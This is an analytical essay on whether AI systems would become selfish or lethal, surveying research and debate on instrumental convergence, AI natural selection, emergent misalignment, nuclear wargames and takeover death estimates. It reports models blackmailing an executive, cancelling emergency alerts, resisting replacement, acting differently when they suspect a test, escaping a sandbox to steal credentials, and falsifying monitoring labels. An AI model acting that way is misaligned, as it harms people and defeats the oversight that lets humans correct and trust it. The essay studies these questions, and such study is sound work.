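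Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else. A man is more likely to get whatever he wants by eating people than by eating poison. That doesn't make him dangerous, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two. Likewise, almost any agent would do better with enormous resources than with none, but most agents could also settle for a moderate amount. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

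Sharadin accepts that more resources might always help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. But Sharadin argues that pursuing more is harder and riskier than pursuing a moderate amount, and could end in disaster. This is a good point about people and present machines, but it gets weaker as machines become more capable. Gallow objects that we can't assume the drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises, because a drawback is whatever the agent dislikes. But the risk of failure does shrink, because an agent that is better at achieving its goals will fail less often.

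Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. This problem mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, because it could then bring about whatever outcome it wanted most. The critics' arguments are therefore least reassuring about the most capable machines.

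Philosophers also dispute whether an agent must protect its goals. According to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, instrumental rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue it. But an agent still considering the change would judge it by its current goal, as Häggström's paperclip machine does.

### Goals that make a machine safer

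Even supporters of instrumental convergence accept some of this criticism. The strength of the pull towards power depends on the goal, and *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that without knowing that strength we have "an incentive, not a prediction".

Bounded goals, which a limited achievement can satisfy, give a machine weaker reasons to seek power. But the goal has to limit the effort the machine spends as well as the amount it must achieve. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recount them, since it can never be completely certain of the number.

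An AI with a short task also has less reason to preserve itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that survival is useful to a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee, whereas a broad goal makes survival and resources useful on a much larger scale and for much longer.

A goal can also depend on what people currently want. Suppose the robot wants to serve its owner, and coffee is worth 1 if it is good for the owner but −1 if it would react badly with the owner's medicine. The robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a bad reaction, and expects the owner to switch it off only in that case. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while disabling it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, even with no penalty for disabling it. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, because it expects the owner to use it only to prevent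 harm.

Russell recommends building machines on this principle. As Sarma and Hay describe the proposal, a machine's only purpose would be to realise human values, and it would start out uncertain what those values were and learn about them from people's choices. In the coffee example, the robot would have less reason to leave the switch alone if it thought its owner often made mistakes, and no reason to if it stopped caring about the owner.

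### Which human motives remain

A mind without evolved drives, or learned substitutes for them, would want status, revenge or a career only as a means to something else. It would have no reason to keep punishing an enemy once there was nobody left to deter, and it wouldn't humiliate its victims for satisfaction.

The desire for resources, fear of a future threat, ideology and obedience need no evolved drive, so a machine could have any of them. An obedient machine could also serve the motives that evolution gave to humans, such as ambition and hatred, if the person giving the orders had them. Pinker doubts that an evil genius could use robots for mass murder, partly because the genius would have to recruit accomplices who were perfectly loyal, competent and discreet. But if the robots obeyed every order, the genius would need far fewer accomplices.

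## How training could make an AI selfish, and what current models do

A machine that never evolved could still acquire human-like or ruthless motives from the way people build and sell it. It might copy them from human writing, or learn them when developers reward it for results. Selfish AI systems might also become common because they outcompete less selfish ones. Experiments on language models offer some evidence about the first two routes and very little about the third.

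### Imitation and reward

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict human text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people like or that solve a problem.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), argues that imitation and reward produce very different characters. The argument has five steps:

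1. An AI that could found companies or invent new sciences would not be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work.
2. There are only two realistic explanations. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for whatever actions will bring them about. Byrnes calls the second "consequentialism".
3. An imitator is mostly decent, because most of the people it copies are.
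4. A consequentialist is ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent this.
5. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so a superintelligence will have to be a consequentialist.

Byrnes concludes that a superintelligence will be ruthless unless somebody invents techniques to prevent it. He thinks it makes little difference whether it develops from language models or another kind of AI, since either would need consequentialism to become superintelligent.

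The fourth step relies on how optimisation changes innocent aims. A machine with the aim of making a person happy will choose whatever makes happiness most probable, which might mean drugging the person by force. Similarly, an aversion to lying becomes an aversion to getting caught lying. OpenAI's boat-racing program, which circled for points instead of finishing the race, is a harmless example. "Sociopath" is slightly misleading for such a machine, because human sociopaths usually want things for themselves. Byrnes's argument gives reason to expect disregard for others, and self-protection where it is useful, but not self-regard.

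Humans are a counterexample, because most of them aren't ruthless even though they pursue outcomes and invented science and industry without anyone to imitate. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts, and thinks nobody knows how to build an equivalent. A commenter replied that language models may already have absorbed something like those instincts from human text. Reinforcement learning would then start from a humane character, and might produce an agent that pursues its goals as a decent inventor would.

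Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box with no new human text. To progress as humanity has since 30,000 BC, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so Byrnes thinks they would have to keep whatever achieved results. Over the centuries, that selection would dilute the influence of the original human text.

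The commenter objected that people in the box would keep their social instincts, so a model that lost them would be a poor imitation of a person. This is a good objection to the claim that imitation can't lead to discovery. But it doesn't show that anyone knows how to make an imitation that good, and the commenter also thought developers would probably create ruthless machines by accident. Developers could keep retraining the models in good character as the models learned. Nobody knows whether that would be enough after centuries of other training, because nobody has run a similar experiment.

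The third step is also open to question, since human text is full of villains for a model to imitate.

### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that machines will go through natural selection, whereas Pinker, Zador and LeCun assume that they don't. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that their traits persist in later generations, and that some variants spread more than others, so it can happen without genes or bodies. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies make many different ones, copy the successful designs and abandon the rest.

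Suppose one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy the rival. Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to favour agents that deceive people, gain influence and discourage anyone from switching them off. One responsible developer couldn't prevent this, because other developers' agents would displace its own. Altruism does evolve in nature, but mainly among relatives or between animals that can return a favour, and humans would be neither kin nor useful partners to much more capable machines.

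Selection of this kind can work quickly. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents cut legal corners, and that customers copy each of them 10 per cent more often than an honest agent. After about 48 generations, half of all agents will cut corners, and a generation of AI could be very short. But now suppose that inspectors catch and delete some of the corner-cutters in each generation. They will spread only if

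(1 + a)(1 − d) > 1,

where a is their advantage in being copied and d is the share that inspectors delete. With an advantage of 10 per cent, deleting just over 9 per cent of them per generation is enough to make them die out. Whether competition favours selfishness therefore depends on what the selectors reward and how much they can detect.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, base their reply to Hendrycks on this point. Dog breeding meets the same three conditions, but it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people kill any dog that attacks humans or prevent it from breeding. A population counts as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw.

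Competition between companies doesn't have to change this. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate. It has far more uses than an aeroplane, so nobody can list all the ways it might fail, and engineers don't understand its inner workings. They point out that breeders knew nothing about genes either, although some accidentally produced poisonous potatoes.

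A selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile, which would reduce d in the formula. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would have to be selfish already to want to deceive its breeders, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is a fair criticism of a purely Darwinian account. But if rewarding results had already made some systems ruthless, deception could help them survive selection.

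Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that if systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete without human supervision, then after many generations they might well seek dominance and resist being switched off.

Viktor Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), think AI could soon reach that point. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which affects whether people can control a system, while animal breeders mostly selected for traits that don't affect control, like fur colour or the taste of milk. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs became superhuman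 without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about systems that can write software and spend money.

Müller and his co-authors also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it. Boudry compares the people who do this to the many farmers who bred medieval crops, and argues that many selectors with different tastes would produce many kinds of AI instead of one selfish kind. This makes it less likely that most AI systems would become selfish, but one dangerous kind might still be enough to cause a disaster.

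If feral AI did appear, attempts to delete it would favour the copies best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, or predators their prey. In a footnote, Boudry concedes that humans did wipe out several giant Ice Age mammals, but thinks the comparison fails because humanity, unlike the mammoths, would have tame AI systems on its side. That defence works only if the tame systems are about as capable as the feral ones and remain loyal.

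Both sides want to stop people from releasing AI systems that can copy themselves. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

### Narrow training and broad hostility

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments most often cited as evidence of machine malice. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

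The retrained model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time to eight selected questions, compared with 0 per cent for the original. On 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model therefore seems to have responded more to the implication that the code's author was secretly harming a customer than to the code itself.

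Betley and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in more capable models, rising from almost nothing in weaker ones to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. More recent studies have found a more complicated pattern. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight downloadable models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including anti-human sentiment. They scored each behaviour by dividing its rise by the largest rise possible. A model that misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers before the training and 60 per cent afterwards would score (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

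| Model | Average rise across all eight behaviours | Rise in anti-human sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 |

How much a model changed has no clear relationship with its size. The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B may have hardly changed because it has an unusual design and the training method altered only part of it. Ministral's score may be too high, because the training also made that model less competent, and a confused answer can look like a bad one. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

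Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) did find a relationship between model size and misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained 12 downloadable models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion, so both studies can be right if insecure code reliably causes misalignment only in very large models. Size is an imperfect measure of capability, since a new small model may outperform an old large one.

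Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete neutral sentences, including one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described hunting the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life first. The hostility usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, based on results from a single smaller model.

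Researchers disagree about what the training changes. According to one theory, a language model can already imitate many characters, and the narrow training makes it act like a villain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that existed before the harmful training. Removing it throughout that training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not had the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

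Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a general switch to an evil character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They could predict which questions would get evil answers by measuring how close the original model's internal representation of each question was to the training data (the average correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73). Writing medical advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the effect. They also found that the internal pattern behind misalignment was similar for medical and financial advice but not for insecure code.

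These results conflict less than they seem to. The Qwen experiment used models that other researchers had trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found a shared pattern for that kind of data. A villainous character may explain what bad advice does to a model without explaining every case, or every answer the model gives.

On either theory, the behaviour doesn't look self-interested. Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A machine plotting for its own benefit would gain nothing by praising Nazis to a stranger, and would have good reason to keep quiet. The models act more like someone playing a villain than someone pursuing an interest. A system playing a villain could still kill people if it controlled real equipment, but these experiments tested only what models write.

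### Text about hostile machines

If models copy characters from their training text, stories about murderous AI might help to create one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on unfiltered web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the unfiltered text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

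Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. The bad one would help an AI pursue any of many possible goals, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or make its successor loyal to it. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and recorded how often it chose the bad action. They had based the artificial documents on the situations in one set of questions and held out a second set to test whether any effect carried over.

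| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the artificial documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model more likely to behave like a dangerous machine, since removing it reduced bad choices by about a third or more. Adding more hostile text had little effect, and none in situations that the added documents didn't cover. Good examples had a far larger effect, which lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on extra hostile text ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps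 because post-training corrects a fault more easily when it is obvious.

The models were all the same size, and small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether capability matters. It also doesn't show that any model wanted to survive, because the models were predicting what an AI assistant would do, and some had learned that AI assistants protect themselves. But whether a machine wants to survive or is imitating one that does may not matter to someone trying to switch it off.

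### Simulated nuclear crises

A few experiments have tested whether models would kill on a large scale in a game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other. On each turn they chose from a long list of actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and wrote out their reasoning.

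In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. All-out attacks were much rarer. No model surrendered or gave its opponent everything it wanted, however badly it was losing. The models also tried to deceive each other about their intentions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, because waiting would then have meant losing.

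The models were acting for the state they had been told to lead, so the games are evidence about ruthlessness on someone else's behalf. The models resemble Valentino's leaders, who choose mass killing as a strategy, more than a machine that wants power for itself. The study compared only three models, from different companies, so it can't establish whether capability makes models more willing to use nuclear weapons. The models were also given only a text description of an invented crisis, and may have treated it as a strategy game in which nobody dies. If a government used similar models for advice, they might treat a real crisis the same way, because they would also receive it as text.

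### Reasoning and cooperation

Economic games test selfishness more directly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In one game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool, which is doubled and divided equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets back 50, and each of the others also gets 50. Everyone finishes with 200 points if all four contribute, but with 100 if nobody does.

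GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed only 20 per cent. Making GPT-4o reason through a few steps before it chose cut its contributions by about half. Reasoning models were also generally less likely to pay to punish players who didn't contribute.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that more reasoning can make a model's choices more selfish. In a single round, keeping the points is the correct way to maximise them, so the reasoning models may have treated the game as a mathematics problem. But groups with more reasoning models also earned less in repeated games, where cooperation is rewarded, because the models pursued their immediate advantage and did not learn to protect their longer-term one. The cleverer students at Warwick cooperated more, because they saw what they would lose by betraying a partner.

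Nobody told the models to earn as much as possible for themselves, so their selfishness wasn't an assigned goal, unlike winning a nuclear crisis. But points are worthless to a language model, and there was no reason to think another player would suffer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

### Blackmail and its disappearance

In the best-known tests, models could protect themselves at a human's expense. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. Each model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the main version of the test, the executive's plans also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model.

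Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room and would die without help, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. The researchers stressed that they had deliberately built an artificial situation with few other options, and knew of no such case in real use.

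Much of this behaviour served an assigned goal. Models that faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals didn't blackmail anyone. Heylighen argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from the user's instructions, and a model that blackmails someone to complete its assignment fits that description. But some models blackmailed someone even when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. The coffee robot in Russell's example would have accepted such a replacement, because the coffee would still have arrived. Those models were therefore either reasoning badly or acting as if their own survival mattered, perhaps because their training text contained so many stories of machines that fought to stay switched on.

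Boudry thinks models in these tests are continuing a story. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he cites Google researcher Séb Krier's observation that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will profess undying love in a romance. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that real deception benefits the deceiver, and that a deployed model's future does not depend on whether its lies succeed.

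Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. The Jerusalem Post reports a similar pattern in other developers' models. If the models were only telling a story, we might expect them to behave worst when they recognised the situation as invented. This doesn't refute Boudry, since a model could declare the situation real as part of the story. But it suggests that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere.

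Newer models do much better on the blackmail tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used these tests to study how well safety training carries over to new situations. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero. Anthropic blamed the earlier behaviour partly on internet text and fiction about power-hungry machines, and wrote new training stories in which AI characters face similar pressure, refuse to do harm and explain why. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples has more effect than removing bad ones.

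Later, more capable Claude models stopped blackmailing, so blackmail did not rise steadily with capability. This is strong evidence that developers can train a particular bad behaviour out of a model, but weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody has thought to test. Newer models are also better at recognising tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's safety testing, reports that the model sometimes said it was being tested, and that in some cases it behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion.

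Other kinds of misbehaviour have continued. In mid-2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI systems and coached whistleblowers. These actions don't share a selfish motive. A model that helps with fraud may be obeying a user, while one that coaches a whistleblower may be acting on something like a principle.

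Boudry argues that a model with no instructions would "just sit there impassively until the end of time". One reader replied that AI agents already pursue goals for short periods, such as an hour, and will soon do so for much longer. A second reader cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and moving between services to avoid detection. This reader called the behavior functional self-preservation but saw no malice or ego in it, only a system that was very good at completing its task. As described, the behavior was closer to the ruthlessness that Byrnes expects from rewarding results than to human selfishness.

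## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would kill people

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Many people doubt this because they can't see why a machine would kill us. If it felt no hatred and had no wish to live for its own sake, it might simply ignore us.

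In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares assumes that a superintelligence is completely indifferent to whether people live and that more resources would always help it achieve its goals. He thinks such a machine would kill everyone, and that any one of several reasons would be enough for it to do so.

### Fuel, side effects and rivals

Yudkowsky writes of an indifferent AI that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Living things also contain energy, which is why animals eat them. The Sun has far more, but Soares argues that a superintelligence would use both, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to harvest.

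How much this matters depends on how much the machine has already built. Life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning every living thing would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, or about thirty years of human energy use. That would greatly help a machine still building its first factories. It would matter little to one that could capture much of the Sun's output, because the Sun emits that much energy in a twenty-thousandth of a second.

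People could also die because of projects that had nothing to do with them. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who disputes much of the essay in a long comment, thinks it more likely that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate.

Soares's other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might not threaten the machine, but a rival superintelligence could. Soares expects that killing everyone would be easier for the machine than watching them all closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

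Soares argues that cows survive because nobody can yet turn their matter into anything more useful, and that horses are a better guide to how an indifferent superintelligence would treat people. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. People keep many of the remaining horses because they enjoy having them around. A machine that enjoyed having people around might keep some too, but Soares is describing one that doesn't.

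### What it would cost to spare people

Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's output (about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth this sunlight to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. His money would run out after about two billion such gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

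Sunlight is only one of the costs. The table gives rough figures for some others.

| What the machine gives up | Share lost | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight for Earth, through a gap that follows the planet | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| Sunlight for Earth, through a permanent gap along its whole orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | The Sun's output |
| Energy to run eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | The Sun's output |
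| Ten guard machines for every person, at 1,000 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | The Sun's output |
| A delay of one month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | The reachable universe |
| A delay of one year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The reachable universe |

The size of the gap depends on whether the collectors can move out of the way as Earth passes. If they can't, the machine would have to leave a whole ring open and lose almost 100,000 times as much sunlight.

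Any delay would reduce the resources the machine could eventually reach, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies are moving out of range. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that this removes about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth fit for humans would slow the machine down by something like a month. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that it would use up well under a billionth of the resources the machine could eventually reach. The loss of sunlight would be smaller still, since the Sun is only one star.

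The machine also has to consider what the survivors might do. It will spare people if

v > s + r × L,

where v is how much it values their survival, s is what it costs to keep and guard them, r is the chance that they seriously harm it anyway, and L is how much it would then lose. Here v, s and L are all shares of everything the machine could otherwise have.

Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce r to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the right-hand side is at most about a billionth. But suppose a weaker machine faces a 1 per cent chance of losing half of everything to human resistance or a rival AI. Sparing people then means an expected loss of 0.5 per cent, at least five million times as much. The most dangerous machine may therefore be one that can defeat humanity but is still vulnerable to it.

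If v is exactly zero, the machine won't give up anything, however small, to spare people. So Soares is right about the machine he describes, even though it would gain almost nothing by killing us. Christiano's main objection is that real machines would probably care about people at least slightly.

### Whether the killing would be needless

A powerful machine would gain a little by killing people for their resources. But if it could avoid killing them by giving up a billionth of its own resources, the killing would be needless in the sense of easily avoidable. An indifferent machine would do it anyway, just as the indifferent builder wouldn't move a fence to save the ants.

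People disagree about whether the machine's purpose would be trivial. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and humans turned out not to be the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would welcome a future full of strange, non-human minds, but they don't expect a hastily built superintelligence to create one. Soares imagines a machine that feels nothing and burns Earth and other inhabited worlds for fuel so that it can fill galaxies with very complex puppet shows that nobody watches.

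Yudkowsky and Soares call such a future a waste. That judgment depends partly on their forecast of what the machine would want, since a machine that used the resources it took to create billions of happy minds would not be wasting them. But they would also condemn that machine if it killed everyone to make room for those minds.

### How much concern would be enough

Christiano observes that people willingly spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's annual income, or about $100, on all sorts of causes, including the environment, strangers, and gods they don't believe in. Minds pick up preferences in messy ways, many of which could lead a machine to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Christiano says he knows of no convincing account of an AI's psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't care at all.

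A reader of Greenblatt's notes shows how a little concern for people could protect them, using the example of a machine that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. For this machine, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them. But it wouldn't give humanity any other stars, because it has better uses for them.

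Soares replies that making a machine care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values in general. He also thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care about something like humans, but doubts that this would save us. It might replace us with a version that suited it better, much as conservationists might one day alter wild animals to stop them suffering. One commenter adds that what the machine cares about might accompany human welfare only until the machine can produce one without the other. A machine that liked human laughter, for instance, would keep people around until it could produce better laughter without them.

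Another commenter suggests that a machine could learn to respect boundaries without caring about humans in particular. It wouldn't want to create people if none existed, but it would avoid trampling on existing people or intelligent octopuses. The idea is promising for machines that learn from human writing, which is full of rules about leaving others alone. But those rules would protect people only if the machine kept following them after becoming powerful enough to ignore them.

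Greenblatt puts numbers on all this. He supposes that misaligned AIs, meaning ones that badly violate their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. He then estimates the chance of human extinction at 15 per cent from industrial expansion, 4 per cent from machines that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5 per cent from the takeover itself, or roughly 25 per cent altogether. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore

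0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half. Christiano likewise thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

Greenblatt calls these notes "pretty low-effort", and the total depends heavily on his guess that there is about an 85 per cent chance the machines would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The reader who supplied the example about stars puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, arguing that if developers had managed to make an AI care about real people, they would probably have prevented the takeover as well.

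Part of Greenblatt's 85 per cent comes from the possibility of aliens that care about humans, rather than from the machine's own feelings. Such aliens might pay the machine to keep us alive, or it might spare us in case it met them later. Soares accepts that a machine might store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens, but doesn't count this as the machine leaving us alone.

A slight motive might also fail. Greenblatt gives three ways this could happen:

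- The machine is impatient, so even a month's delay seems very expensive to it.
- Several machines are racing each other to expand, and any that slowed down for humanity's sake would lose a large share of the resources.
- The machine never gets round to it, as people and organisations often neglect things that they care about only a little.

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it could decide which of them wins. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly.

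People who survived might still live badly. A machine with very little concern for people could boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, because keeping people alive would take fewer resources than preserving the planet. Greenblatt counts that as survival, so his death estimates leave out much of what people would lose.

### Keeping people because they are useful

In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that even a machine indifferent to people would have reasons not to kill them. He says that killing humanity would be difficult, and that Earth's resources are small compared with those in the rest of the universe. A patient machine that didn't yet know which of Earth's resources it might need would also have good reason to preserve them, he adds. Gans notes that people still live with mosquitoes because they know the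 costs of wiping out a species.

Killing gets easier as ability rises, though, as the campaign against the screwworm showed. The argument about options is better, but it gives the machine a reason to preserve only what it might need later. The machine could store seeds, DNA and the contents of every library without keeping eight billion people alive. Gans accepts that a machine might control people in some other way, and suspects that we wouldn't notice.

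Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. She says ants could do plenty of useful jobs, such as cleaning inside pipes, mending small cracks and keeping other insects off crops. We can't get this work by robbing them, and they would do it for a few crumbs. People who expect the worst often say that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. But a superintelligence could talk to us, so it wouldn't face the same obstacle.

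Some animals cooperate without language. Ethiopian wolves catch more rodents when they hunt among grazing gelada monkeys, and they generally leave the young monkeys alone, though they would be easy prey. Humans could kill honeybees but protect them for their honey and pollination. Biologists call this mutualism, and it can last even when one side is much stronger. But the weaker species survives only while it remains useful or harmless, and beekeepers would need far fewer bees if a machine could pollinate crops more cheaply.

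People could remain useful to machines that were better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. A superintelligence whose time was extremely valuable might likewise leave simpler jobs to people.

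Yudkowsky accepts the economics but says it assumes that Betty stays alive. Alice gains nothing by killing Betty because she can't turn Betty's food and house into a better accountant, but a superintelligence might be able to. Trade would protect people only if they produced more of value to the machine than it could produce by using their land, energy and matter itself. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans in the Americas could often gain more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived there.

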